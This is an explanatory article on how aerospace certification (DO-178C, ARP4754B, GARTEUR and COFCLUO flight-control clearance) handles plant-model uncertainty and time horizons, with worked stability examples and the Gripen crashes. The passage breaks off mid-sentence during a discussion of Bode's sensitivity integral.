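# How aerospace and automotive certification handled model and time-horizon assumptions in control software, and what carries over to learned controllers

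## Control software, certification and the two assumptions

Control software computes, many times a second, commands such as how far to deflect an elevator, how wide to open a throttle or how hard to press a brake. Engineers call the physical system under control, with its actuators and sensors, the plant, and the program that commands it the controller. Sensors measure the plant's motion, the controller compares the measurement with what the pilot or driver wants, and the resulting command changes the motion that the sensors measure next. *Control of Flight* (Lavretsky, 2026), a set of slides by a control specialist at Boeing, describes flight control as changing what you do according to what you see and what the pilot commands.

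A closed-loop analysis covers the controller and the plant together. An open-loop analysis replaces the plant with assumed input ranges, such as a minimum and maximum airspeed. Open-loop analysis is easier, and it can show that no calculation in the program overflows. Showing that the aircraft stays within its limits requires a closed-loop analysis, because the result depends on how the aircraft responds.

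Proofs and simulations of control software use a model of the plant (an aircraft, for example), which is a set of equations for how it behaves. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, a project on building software together with the evidence for its certification, write that models of the plant, its sensors and its actuators must approximate the real behaviour accurately enough. Any safety argument for a controller therefore assumes that its model is accurate enough. It also makes an assumption about time, since a simulation may run for a minute, a flight test for some hours, and a proof for as many steps as its author chose.

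### The safety claim

Ideally the designer of a controller could prove this statement:

For every initial state x₀ in X₀, every plant p in P and every time t from 0 to T, the state x(t) lies in the safe set S.

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For an aircraft it includes speed, attitude and rates of rotation. X₀ contains the states from which operation may begin, and S contains the states that count as safe. P is a set of plants because aircraft of the same type differ slightly and each one changes as fuel burns off, cargo shifts the centre of gravity and actuators wear. Conditions around the aircraft, such as gusts, also vary. Each member of P is one way the plant and its surroundings might be. T is the horizon, the period of operation that the claim covers.

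The proof holds for every plant in P, so it covers the real aircraft only if that aircraft is in P. The difference between the model and the real plant is called the model gap, and it is dangerous when it is large enough to put the real plant outside P. Lavretsky lists incorrect assumptions about the system's dynamics among the "unknown unknowns" in which a flight controller must operate, along with corrupted sensors, failed controls and environmental disturbances. Designers can make P larger as a precaution, but a single controller that can handle every plant in a very large set may fly each of them poorly, or may not exist.

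A simulation run tests this claim for only one initial state, one plant and one stretch of time. A flight test uses the real plant, but it covers only one aircraft on one day. Lavretsky describes how industry combines several partial checks. Designers prove closed-loop stability for simplified models, analyse relative stability with models of the subsystems, and then use high-fidelity flight simulation and tests with real hardware in the loop. He wants the design models to be simple because complex ones lead to sensitive control solutions. The designers therefore know that the model in their proof is wrong in detail, and they rely on the later steps to find out whether the error matters.

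### A worked example

Take a single error e, such as the deviation of an aircraft's pitch angle from the commanded angle, scaled so that the limit is 1.0. The error starts at 0.1 and the controller acts every 10 milliseconds, an interval called a tick. In the designer's model, the plant on its own multiplies the error by 1.0200 at each tick. The controller subtracts a correction of 0.0201 times the error. The closed loop is then

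e(k+1) = 1.0200 e(k) − 0.0201 e(k) = 0.9999 e(k),

so that after k ticks the error is 0.1 × 0.9999ᵏ, and it shrinks for ever.

Now let the real plant's own factor be 1.0202, a discrepancy of 0.02 per cent. With the same controller, not one instruction changed, the loop becomes

e(k+1) = 1.0202 e(k) − 0.0201 e(k) = 1.0001 e(k).

This error doubles about every 69 seconds. It reaches the limit when 0.1 × 1.0001ᵏ = 1, which gives k = ln 10 / ln 1.0001, or about 23,000 ticks (230 seconds).

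A 60-second simulation covers 6,000 ticks. The error ends near 0.055 with factor 0.9999 and near 0.18 with factor 1.0001, so both easily pass a test that requires the error to stay below 1.0 for 60 seconds. Plotting the error would show it falling in the first case and rising in the second, which is a good reason to check trends as well as pass marks.

But the tester would need both curves. A simulator built on the designer's model contains the factor 1.0200, so it produces only the falling one. Running it for 230 seconds, or for a year, would not reveal the growing error, because a longer run extends the time horizon without correcting the model. The two assumptions also interact. The growing error does no harm in a missile that flies for one minute, but the same discrepancy in an airliner's controller would reach the limit before the aircraft had finished its climb.

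### Removing the horizon with an invariant

Engineers can prove a system safe for all time, without simulation, by finding an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If every state satisfying the condition is safe, the system is safe after any number of steps, so the claim doesn't depend on the time horizon T.

For the shrinking error, the condition "e is no larger than 0.1 in magnitude" is enough to prove that the error stays below the limit of 1.0. The condition holds at the start, and if it holds at one tick it holds at the next, because multiplying a number of at most 0.1 by 0.9999 gives a number of at most 0.1. With the factor 1.0001, the same condition fails because an error of 0.1 grows to 0.10001. No other positive bound c works either, because an error of c grows to 1.0001c. One line of algebra is enough to find this problem, while a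 simulation of the real plant would take almost four minutes to reach it.

The mathematics for systems that change continuously goes back to a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Roughly, a set of states is invariant if, at every point on its edge, the system moves inward or along the edge. Lavretsky uses the theorem as the basis for the control barrier function, a kind of add-on feedback that holds chosen outputs of an aircraft within limits.

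In a bounded analysis, by contrast, the engineer follows the loop for a fixed number of steps and checks each one. The result is sound for those steps but does not cover later ones. Engineers still use bounded analysis because invariants can be hard to find, even for systems that are safe forever. Other systems are safe only for a while, because a counter fills up or a small clock error accumulates. No invariant exists for these, so the engineer should instead state a horizon, meaning how long the system stays safe, and somebody then has to turn that into an operating limit.

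An invariant removes T but not P. The algebra above works for any plant whose own factor is at most 1.0201, because subtracting the controller's 0.0201 then leaves 1.0000 or less. The real plant's factor is 1.0202, just above that limit. A stronger correction of 0.0300 would have tolerated factors up to 1.0300. Engineers call this kind of slack a margin. In a real aircraft, though, delays in sensors and actuators limit how strong a correction can be before it causes instability.

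P also includes disturbances. Suppose the model's factor of 1.0200 is exactly right but a steady wind adds a small amount w to the error at every tick. A bound of 1.0 is invariant only if 0.9999 + w is at most 1.0, so w may not exceed 0.0001. If the designer assumed w was 0.0001 but it is actually 0.0002, the error climbs towards 2.0. After 60 seconds the error is about 0.96, so the simulation test would still pass, but it crosses the limit about four seconds later.

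Lavretsky puts "safe" in quotation marks when he writes about control barrier functions, and holds that robustness and margins are the only guaranteed features of a control design. That is arguably too strong, since margins are also derived from a model. But it usefully corrects the idea that a proof covering all time also covers all aircraft.

### Verification, validation and the division of labour

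Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a product meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification is right for the intended use. In the example, the specification might require the software to output a correction of 0.0201 times the error at every tick. Verification would show that the code computes this correction, while validation would show that 0.0201 is the right number for the aircraft, which requires knowledge of the aircraft. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or model satisfies a stated property in every case the proof's assumptions allow.

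Certification is a legal act. *DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012), a talk by an engineer at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, defines it as the regulatory authority's recognition that a product, service, organisation or person complies with the requirements. To have an aircraft design certified, the manufacturer must convince the authority that it has taken every required step.

Civil aviation splits the safety claim between two sets of documents. The central document for software is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American non-profit in which industry and government write aviation standards by consensus, publishes it. EUROCAE, the European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C.

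Developers who follow DO-178C take a set of requirements as given and verify that the software satisfies them. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, NASA researcher Holloway explains that the standard's committee deliberately left system safety analysis out of scope. He reconstructs the unstated reasoning that if the requirements include everything necessary for safety, then software that meets them is safe. He concedes that correctness does not imply safety in general. It does here only because some other process must already have delivered complete requirements.

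*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a later study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), draws the whole argument as a diagram. The conclusion at the top is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two premises support it: the high-level software requirements properly refine the system requirements, and the executable code satisfies those high-level requirements. The diagram shows the validity of the system requirements as an assumption, with no evidence beneath it. The one route back to the system level is for requirements that software developers introduce and that do not trace to any system requirement. Developers must pass these to the people who assess system safety.

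At the system level, *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), from the engineering society SAE, covers validation of the requirements, including the assumptions behind them, as well as verification of the design. SAE refers readers to DO-178C for details of software development. Its companion, ARP4761, covers methods of safety assessment, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on showing that an aircraft's systems comply with the underlying regulation. Car makers have a comparable standard, ISO 26262, that spans requirements, software and hardware. System engineers are therefore responsible for the set P and the horizon T, where anyone writes them down, and a software team can complete its work without seeing either.

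The amount of checking the software team must do depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the number of objectives at each level under the previous edition, DO-178B. The table adds the degree of structural coverage that Holloway describes, meaning how much of the code the tests have exercised.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B | Structural coverage |
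|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | Every decision takes every outcome |
| C | Major | 57 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 28 | None |
| E | No effect | 0 | None |

Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests to meet the Level B criterion and also show that each condition within a decision affects the outcome on its own. This is demanding for code with intricate logic. The controller in the worked example has no logic, only one multiplication, so a single test would meet every coverage criterion in the table. Coverage depends only on the code and the tests, and that test would give the same result whether the software was meant for the plant with factor 1.0200 or the one with 1.0202.

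### Where the failures come from

There is some evidence that the requirements are the weaker half of the claim. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, concluded from incident reports that essentially all flight software failures stem from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He places the weak point at the step where engineers turn system requirements into software requirements. Companies do not publish their internal data, so his sample consists of failures bad enough to prompt an investigation, supplemented by what he calls anecdotal evidence.

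Rushby's example is fuel management. The software is correct if it pumps fuel between the tanks exactly as its requirements specify, but the aircraft needs balance, tolerable structural loads and a steady supply of fuel to the engines. Rushby adopts a term from Littlewood and others, "perfect", for software that meets such needs and not merely its written requirements. Perfect software never suffers a safety failure, however long it operates. In the notation of the safety claim, perfection means that the claim covers the real plant and that T is unbounded.

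Rushby uses the term to explain an oddity in the scheme. Regulators tie software levels to tolerable failure rates, down to one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures, but the objectives all concern correctness, and higher levels just add more of them. He argues that more evidence of correctness makes perfection more probable. The chance of failure is then at most the chance that the software is imperfect multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails. Aircraft certification in effect sets the second probability at 1, so the limit on the chance of failure is simply the probability of imperfection. From recorded incidents, he roughly estimates that DO-178B at Level A may reduce this probability only to about one in ten thousand, with extensive testing of whole systems and aircraft making up part of the difference.

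The safety record was nonetheless very good. Rushby and Holloway both wrote, around 2011 and 2012, that investigators had attributed no fatal accident in commercial service to a software error. That was before the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and the claim covered only errors in the software, not in the requirements given to it. Rushby credits the record partly to factors outside the documents: long experience in a small number of companies, close supervision of suppliers by the aircraft makers, and slow change from one generation of aircraft to the next. In the United States, designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA approves but the companies employ, did much of the day-to-day checking. Rushby thinks this arrangement is defensible because they know the system better than an outsider could, but he worried that outsourcing would weaken it.

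### From DO-178 to DO-178C

Work on a common approach began in 1980, and the first DO-178 appeared in January 1982. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011) describes it as a set of best practices. It had three tiers of software (critical, essential and non-essential) but no specific objectives, and applicants had to meet its intent. Users soon agreed that it needed revision, in part because it was unclear which documents the authorities wanted to see.

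DO-178A followed in 1985 and described the development and verification processes. Newcomers to avionics struggled with it. Elliott, who worked at Boeing, reports that projects failed because applicants and authorities misunderstood each other, and that certification practice differed widely between regions.

DO-178B, published in December 1992, was a complete rewrite. It introduced the five levels from A to E and tables of objectives that set out what developers must achieve but leave the method to them. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee worked on its successor from March 2005 to November 2011, under instructions to keep the new edition compatible with the old one wherever possible. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B after almost twenty years and is dated 13 December 2011, is therefore an update. According to Shankar and colleagues, it has around 71 objectives. Most of the new material is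 in separate documents on tool qualification, model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (DO-333).

The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, recognised the new edition, DO-178C, in 2013. The FAA's current text, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), calls DO-178C an acceptable means of showing compliance, but not the only one. EASA's current text, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), also allows a company to propose another method if that method ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

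DO-178C remains the base document. In a June 2026 status report, the FAA (2026) listed a further supplement in preparation, DO-395, on off-the-shelf and open-source software, with an accompanying revised advisory circular.

### Why no one certifies software alone

The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware* defines a product, for certification purposes, as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. The agency approves software as part of the systems that go into a product, so strictly speaking there is no "DO-178C certified" software, although companies sometimes advertise it. Equipment makers can obtain a separate authorisation for an article such as a navigation receiver, and the FAA accepts DO-178C for the software inside it. That authorisation does not by itself allow anyone to install the article in an aircraft.

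According to Rushby, the authority wants to assess the complete aircraft or engine because experience has shown that many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between systems their designers thought of as separate, often after a fault in one of them. He cites an incident in which false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched led to the retraction of the slats on the wing's leading edge during take-off. Slats provide extra lift at low speed. Someone examining either system alone could easily have missed the connection.

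The rule fits the safety claim, because a controller is safe only in a loop with a particular plant. When the same code goes into a different aircraft, the set P has to change too. The FAA's 2017 circular allows the original approval of unmodified software to serve as the basis for approval in a new installation, provided the service history is acceptable and the software level is high enough for the new use. Neither condition covers whether the new plant behaves like the old one. The system-level safety process has to determine that, and it can do so only if someone there knows what the original designers assumed.

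## Clearing flight control laws against an uncertain aircraft model

Before a new fighter flies, its manufacturer has to write down much of the set P, the range of plants that the safety claim must cover. Many modern fighters are unstable without their computers, so the authorities want evidence that the control law, the rule the controller follows, works for every aircraft in that range. European engineers call this work clearance. It shows where the control law is safe within the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, angles of attack and loadings in which the aircraft may fly. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a wing stalls when this angle is too large.

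Manufacturers publish little about how they clear flight control laws. A rare public account comes from GARTEUR, a European collaboration on aeronautics research, which ran a project on clearance from April 1999 to September 2002. The participants were six research institutes, six universities and seven companies, including Airbus, BAE Systems, Dassault and Saab. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) summarises the project.

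Its main test case was HIRM+, a computer model of a generic fighter with a canard, a small surface ahead of the main wing. The aerodynamic data came from wind tunnel tests and from flights of an unpowered scale model dropped from the air. The project team widened the flight envelope and gave the parameters uncertainty ranges. The model's equations leave out the effects of air compressibility at high subsonic speeds, so no choice of parameter values can reproduce them. This omission hardly matters in a benchmark, but in a real clearance it would be a modelling error that the declared ranges do not cover.

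### From model to flight restriction

Clearance is the fourth of five phases in developing a control law, after desktop design, piloted simulation and ground tests with real hardware, and before flight tests.

Engineers begin with a full nonlinear model of the aircraft and its controller, in which every uncertain quantity has a declared range. Some of these quantities vary, such as the aircraft's mass during a mission, and their ranges are usually well known. Others have a definite value that nobody has measured exactly, such as the strength of the tailplane's effect on pitch. Fighters require many more cases because they carry different weapons and fuel tanks, and their control law may switch to a backup when a sensor fails.

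Next the engineers linearise the model, replacing its nonlinear equations with linear ones that hold for small movements around a chosen speed, altitude and angle of attack. Linear equations make stability quick to calculate. The engineers first study the aircraft without its controller and vary one parameter at a time to learn which ones matter most.

The main search method is gridding. Engineers pick points across the flight envelope and, at each one, test every combination of the uncertain parameters' minimum and maximum values. With n parameters there are 2ⁿ combinations per point, so five parameters give 32 and twenty give more than a million. For each criterion, the engineers record all violations and also the worst combination, even if it passes.

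Engineers then run nonlinear simulations of the problem areas found in the linear analysis. They also simulate effects that linear equations cannot represent, such as a control surface reaching the end of its travel. Some of these simulations have a pilot at the controls. Finally, the engineers write a clearance report that accounts for every violation. They can change the control law, show that a reduced margin is acceptable, or restrict the flight envelope to keep the aircraft out of conditions where the model is too uncertain.

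### The four criteria

A feedback loop becomes unstable when a disturbance travels once around it, returns at full strength and reinforces the original. To measure how close a loop is to this point, engineers cut it at an actuator in the model, feed in sine waves of different frequencies, and calculate how strong (the gain) and how late (the phase lag) each one comes back. The loop reaches the point of instability when a wave returns with a gain of exactly 1 and a lag of 180 degrees. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could change before this happens, and the phase margin is the amount by which the lag could increase.

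The first HIRM+ criterion uses a Nichols diagram, which plots the loop's gain against its phase. The curve may not enter an exclusion zone around the critical point. *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques* (Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen) gives dimensions for such a zone in another of the project's test cases. With every parameter at its nominal value, the curve must stay clear of the point by 6 decibels (a factor of 2) in gain and 35 degrees in phase. Once the uncertainties are included, the gain requirement falls to 4.5 decibels (a factor of about 1.7), presumably because the uncertainty ranges now account for some of the error that the margin was there to absorb.

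Selier and colleagues write that these boundaries come from practical experience and are "not sacrosanct", so a small violation need not lead to a flight restriction if further investigation shows that none is needed. The margin covers the part of P that nobody has listed. Experience is a reasonable guide to its size as long as the new aircraft resembles earlier ones, but the same zone is weaker evidence for a very unusual design.

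The second criterion concerns eigenvalues, numbers that describe how each natural motion of the closed loop grows or decays. If the real part σ of an eigenvalue is positive, the motion doubles every ln 2/σ seconds. For HIRM+, the criterion allowed slow growth. Lowenberg and Jones give the limits for the Harrier test case in *Harrier Aircraft Control Law Clearance Analysis Using a Bifurcation-Based Method*. A steady divergence must take more than 7 seconds to double, and a very slow oscillation must take more than 20 seconds. Faster oscillations must not grow at all.

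The faulty loop in the previous section's worked example, whose error doubled about every 69 seconds, would easily pass this test. The criterion therefore has an implicit time horizon. A deviation that doubles every 7 seconds grows about 380-fold in a minute, so the rule is safe only if somebody corrects the deviation well before then. A later civil project allowed doubling times above 6 seconds, on the stated grounds that a pilot is in the loop. This also assumes that pilots respond quickly enough, which the eigenvalue limit does not check.

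The third criterion addresses pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections take effect so late that they reinforce the motion they were meant to stop. One part limits how steeply the lag between stick and aircraft increases with frequency, because when the increase is steep, moving the stick slightly faster makes the lag much larger. The other part limits the pitch response to about 0.16 degrees per pound of stick force at the frequency where pitch attitude lags stick force by 180 degrees, so that even a forceful pilot has little effect at this dangerous frequency.

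The fourth criterion is a pull-up test in nonlinear simulation. The simulated pilot pulls the stick fully back, once gradually over three seconds and once almost instantly. The aircraft must not exceed an angle of attack of 29 degrees or 7 g for any combination of parameters in the declared ranges.

Industry also uses nonlinear stability criteria, and the project had planned to include one. The teams dropped it because basic problems in applying it to the models would have taken too long to solve. Three of the four remaining criteria were linear.

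### What gridding leaves out

Gridding relies on the assumption that the worst case lies at a corner of the parameter ranges, with every value at its minimum or maximum. Bates and colleagues tested this on a detailed model of a research Harrier, a jet that can take off and land vertically, with five uncertain parameters: the centre of gravity, the pitch inertia, and three aerodynamic effects on pitch. At three of seven flight conditions, the worst combination for the stability margin was inside the ranges. At 110 knots, for example, the worst values of pitch inertia and centre of gravity, two of the three most influential parameters, were both near the middle. Gridding had found a milder worst case, so its result was too optimistic.

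Lowenberg and Jones found a more serious discrepancy with the same Harrier model. Their method comes from bifurcation analysis, which studies how the steady states of a nonlinear system change as its parameters change. A continuation algorithm follows a steady flight condition as one quantity varies smoothly, and the engineer evaluates the clearance criterion at points along that path. Lowenberg and Jones first varied the nominal aircraft's angle of attack across its range to find where it came closest to failing the criterion. At that angle, they varied the uncertain parameters one at a time, repeating the process until the worst combination stopped changing.

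The baseline gridding analysis had found no violations at any of the seven flight conditions. The bifurcation method found that the stability margin criterion failed at three of them, and it took about two-fifths as long as the baseline. At 130 knots, the baseline had cleared angles of attack from −0.4 to 16 degrees, but the bifurcation method cleared only 4 to 16 degrees.

The extra violations came from a rule about combining errors. When several aerodynamic uncertainties apply at once, industry multiplies each by a reduction factor, on the argument that several large errors are unlikely to coincide. The baseline always applied all three aerodynamic uncertainties together, each scaled down. Lowenberg and Jones also tried one or two of them with less scaling, and this almost always gave worse results. They too used only minimum and maximum values, to keep the comparison fair, so the extra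 violations did not depend on values inside the ranges.

All of these cases were aircraft within the declared set P that the procedure had left out, so a finer grid over the flight envelope would not have found them. Lowenberg and Jones do not claim to have found the worst case, since their search is valid only near the angles of attack it examined.

### Clearing a whole region with mu-analysis

To clear the points between the grid points as well, an engineer needs a proof that covers a continuous range. One of the five techniques that the GARTEUR teams tried, mu-analysis, offers this. The engineer rewrites the linear model as two connected blocks. M contains everything known, and Δ contains the uncertain parameters, each scaled so that its declared range runs from −1 to 1. The structured singular value, written μ, is then

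μ = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

calculated at each frequency. The determinant reaches zero when the loop can sustain an oscillation at that frequency, which is the edge of instability. If μ stays below 1 at every frequency, any Δ that destabilises the loop must lie outside the declared ranges, and the whole region is stable.

In the previous section's example, suppose the designer declares that the plant multiplies the error by 1.0200 + 0.0003δ at each tick, where δ lies between −1 and 1. With a correction of 0.0201, the loop reaches the edge of stability when 0.9999 + 0.0003δ = 1, so δ = 1/3 and μ = 3. The controller fails because a third of the declared uncertainty is enough to destabilise it. With the stronger correction of 0.0300, δ would have to reach about 33, so μ is about 0.03 and the controller passes easily.

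Calculating μ exactly takes too long when there are many parameters, so software computes an upper and a lower bound. An upper bound below 1 clears the region. A lower bound above 1 comes with a specific combination of parameters that makes the loop unstable. If 1 lies between the bounds, the result is inconclusive. In one Harrier example from Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, in *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, standard software left a gap of 0.21 between the peaks of the two bounds, and a better search reduced it to 0.09. They also warn that airframe vibrations can produce peaks in μ so narrow that they fall between the frequencies the software checks. Mu-analysis can therefore have a gridding problem too, along the frequency axis.

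The proof also applies only to the two-block model, which simplifies the nonlinear one. For the Harrier, the two models agreed well for small movements with nominal parameters but less well with random parameter values. However, gridding time grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and in the Harrier study mu-analysis was faster once there were more than about eight.

### Searching for the worst case

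Another approach treats clearance as a search problem. The engineer writes the criterion, such as the smallest stability margin or the largest angle of attack, as a function of the uncertain parameters, and an optimisation algorithm looks for the parameter values that make it worst. A full nonlinear simulation can compute the function, so this method needs no linear model and can handle any criterion the engineer can express mathematically.

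The search can also include the pilot's inputs. In *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite (2005) used ADMIRE, a Swedish fighter model that was also one of the GARTEUR test cases. The simulated pilot could set the pitch and roll stick to full or half deflection in either direction, once a second for five seconds, which gives about a million sequences. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, searched for the sequence that produced the largest angle of attack within ten seconds. They compared the result with the Clonk manoeuvre, an aggressive sequence that Saab had developed in piloted simulation to reveal a tendency to lose control.

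| Pilot inputs | Aircraft parameters | Peak angle of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clonk manoeuvre | Nominal | 16° |
| Clonk manoeuvre | Worst found | 29° |
| Worst found for nominal aircraft | Nominal | 50° |
| Same inputs as the row above | Worst found for those inputs | 62° |
| Worst found, searched jointly | Worst found, searched jointly | 69° |

The joint search gave a higher peak than searching for the inputs first and the parameters second, because the worst inputs for one set of aircraft parameters are not the worst for another. Intuition was also unreliable, since moving the centre of gravity to the limit that a flight mechanics expert would probably have chosen reduced the peak in the 62-degree case to 49 degrees. The 69-degree figure is best interpreted as a loss of control, because by the sixth second the aircraft had left the range of the model's aerodynamic data and the simulation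 had to stop.

These methods offer different guarantees. The table compares them for a criterion that each can handle.

| Method | If it finds no violation | If it reports a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gridding | The criterion holds at the tested points | The violation is real in the model |
| Mu-analysis, upper bound | The criterion holds throughout the region, in the simplified model | It may be a false alarm |
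| Optimisation search | A worse case may still exist | The violation is real in the model |
| Bifurcation method | A worse case may exist away from the conditions examined | The violation is real in the model |

### Industry's verdict and the civil follow-up

Ten flight control specialists from the participating companies read the teams' reports and completed 21 evaluations of the five techniques, at least three per technique. They rated how many kinds of problem a technique could handle, whether it was too cautious or too optimistic, how reliably it found the worst cases, and how much effort it took. The companies could already clear control laws, so they wanted to know whether the new techniques would save money or find more of the bad cases.

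The specialists considered optimisation the most promising because it could handle both linear and nonlinear criteria. They liked the link between bifurcation results and the physics of the aircraft. They thought mu-analysis best suited to the end of design or the start of clearance, and said it had to become less conservative before anyone could use it for clearance itself. The other two techniques had narrower uses. The specialists thought one, which measures how far a changed system differs from the nominal one, was useful for finding critical areas. They recommended the other, which checks the coefficients of the equation that determines the eigenvalues, for a closer look at regions near a limit. The specialists were judging written reports on methods still in development, so their opinions are better evidence of what industry needed than of which mathematics is best.

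Civil manufacturers rely more on nonlinear analysis than military ones do, so their representatives preferred optimisation and bifurcation analysis. The project recommended a civil benchmark, and the European Union later funded one in COFCLUO (February 2007 to January 2010), which used models of a generic passenger aircraft. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes Airbus's practice at the time as mainly gridding and Monte Carlo simulation, which tests randomly chosen cases. Airbus wanted to find bad behaviour earlier, when a design change is cheap, and to clear continuous regions rather than finite sets of points.

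COFCLUO developed both searches that look for violations and proofs that clear whole regions. Garulli, Masi and colleagues (2010, *D2.3.5 Final Report WP2.3*) divided the flight envelope into tiles and tried to prove the aircraft stable throughout each one, splitting a tile when the proof failed. In a test over speed and Mach number, the quickest method took about eight and a half hours and cleared 99 per cent of the area where a preliminary grid check had found no unstable points. The only method to clear all of it took 30 hours. The proofs treat parameters such as mass and speed as constant, which is reasonable when they change slowly compared with the motions under study.

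The project also proposed a way to account for part of the model gap. Engineers compare the eigenvalues of the simplified model with those of the detailed models it was derived from, take the largest difference, and tighten the stability limit by that amount. A simplification error then makes the criterion stricter rather than invalidating the proof. Garulli and colleagues acknowledge that the measured error may understate the true error, because they could compare the models only on a coarse grid where the fit was best. The correction also does not cover differences between the detailed models and the real aircraft. Airbus intended to use the techniques in development first, and perhaps propose them to the authorities once it was confident in them.

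### The Gripen crashes

On 2 February 1989, a prototype of the JAS 39 Gripen, a Saab fighter that is unstable in pitch without its computers, crashed on landing during one of its first test flights. The pilot survived. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project*, the chief investigator saw no sign of pilot error.

A second Gripen crashed at an air show in Stockholm in August 1993. Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash* reports that the aircraft was completing a full turn at 154 knots, about 280 metres up, when its nose suddenly dropped. The pilot tried to correct this, but the aircraft did not respond properly. It rolled, pitched up and stalled, and he ejected.

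*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), an updated version of a 1989 lecture by the control engineer Gunter Stein, attributes the first crash to unstable oscillations with saturated actuators and the second to similar causes. An actuator saturates when it reaches its maximum deflection or maximum speed. Reaching maximum speed, called rate limiting, adds a delay to the control loop.

Suppose a control surface can move at up to 60 degrees per second, and the control law commands it to swing sinusoidally 5 degrees each way once per second. The command changes at no more than about 31 degrees per second, so the surface can follow. If the swing grows to 20 degrees each way, the command changes at up to 126 degrees per second. The surface then moves at full speed all the time, in a zigzag that reaches only 15 degrees each way. It turns back down when the falling command crosses its position, about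 0.12 seconds after the command peaks, which is a phase lag of 41 degrees. The phase lag of such a zigzag is arccos(a/A), where A is the commanded swing and a is the achieved swing, so a command of 25 degrees each way produces a lag of 53 degrees.

Saab engineers Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997) report in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* that the flight control system of an unstable fighter like the Gripen typically provides 45 degrees of phase margin. Rate limiting adds phase lag, which can use up the entire margin. The pilot can make matters worse by responding to the delay with a larger correction, which saturates the actuator further. In *Phase compensation*, a report from the German aerospace centre DLR, Hanke (1998) calls the lag added by rate limiting the primary cause of the resulting instability between aircraft and pilot.

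Linear margins cannot reveal this problem. In a linear model, doubling the command doubles the response, so the margin is the same for a gentle movement and a violent one. The Nichols, eigenvalue and pilot-oscillation criteria in the HIRM+ benchmark are linear, so they cover many plants but only movements small enough that no actuator saturates. The pull-up test does include saturation, but it is a single pull on the stick, and a pilot-induced oscillation needs several reversals.

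Saturation also limits what any control law can do for an unstable aircraft. In the worked example, the plant adds 0.02 times the error at every tick. If the actuator could remove no more than 0.01 per tick, the error would keep growing once it exceeded 0.5, although the safety limit was 1.0. Stein makes the general point that a controller with limited power can stabilise an unstable system only within some region around the desired state. When he simulated a simple control law for another unstable aircraft, small commands produced an ordinary response. At a certain command size the actuator began to saturate, and with a slightly larger command the aircraft diverged.

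The danger was already known in 1993, according to Australian Aviation, which reported that earlier tests had shown extreme stick movements could cause a loss of control. If so, the assumption that failed was about the inputs, namely that nobody would fly the aircraft that way at low altitude. A Swedish parliamentary commission examined how the programme had reported its difficulties. FV-nytt's *Positivt innehåll* (1994) says the commission found the authorities' reports to the government satisfactory, but thought the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control system's problems in the years before the first crash.

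Saab redesigned the control laws after the first crash. Stein expected the benefit to be limited, because a control law that requires less speed from the actuators also controls an unstable aircraft less well. After the second crash, Saab addressed the delay itself. FlightGlobal reported that the new P11 software contained eleven filters for pitch, roll and yaw, which limited the effect of stick movements when the control surfaces approached their maximum speed. Rundqwist and colleagues describe software rate limiters that keep the hydraulic actuators from reaching their own limits and compensate for the lost phase. Phase compensation aims to make the surface reverse as soon as the command does, even if it has not yet reached the commanded position. The redesign succeeded, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996.

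### Why margins cannot be arbitrarily large

Larger linear margins would leave more room for delays of this kind, but an aircraft's instability limits how large they can be. Stein showed this with the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. He worked at Honeywell, which supplied the aircraft's control hardware and software. In some flight conditions, without control, a deviation in the X-29's pitch would grow at a rate p of about 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares controlling it to balancing a stick one foot long.

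His argument uses the sensitivity S, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at each frequency. Where |S| is below 1 the feedback helps, and where it is above 1 the feedback makes matters worse. A high peak in |S| also means that the loop comes close to the dangerous point, so its margins are small. For an aircraft with one unstable motion, a result that goes back to Hendrik Bode states that

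∫ ln |S| dω = πp,

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω. For a stable aircraft the right-hand side is zero. Any reduction in sensitivity at some frequencies therefore requires an increase at others, and an unstable aircraft has an additional amount πp to accommodate. Stein calls this quantity "dirt", which a designer can move around but never remove.

In theory the designer could spread it thinly over very high frequencies. In practice actuators, computers and the flexible airframe behave predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth and puts at 40 radians per second for the X-29. All the dirt has to fit below it. If the controller must perform well up to 3 radians per second, the smallest possible peak for Stein's idealised shape of S is

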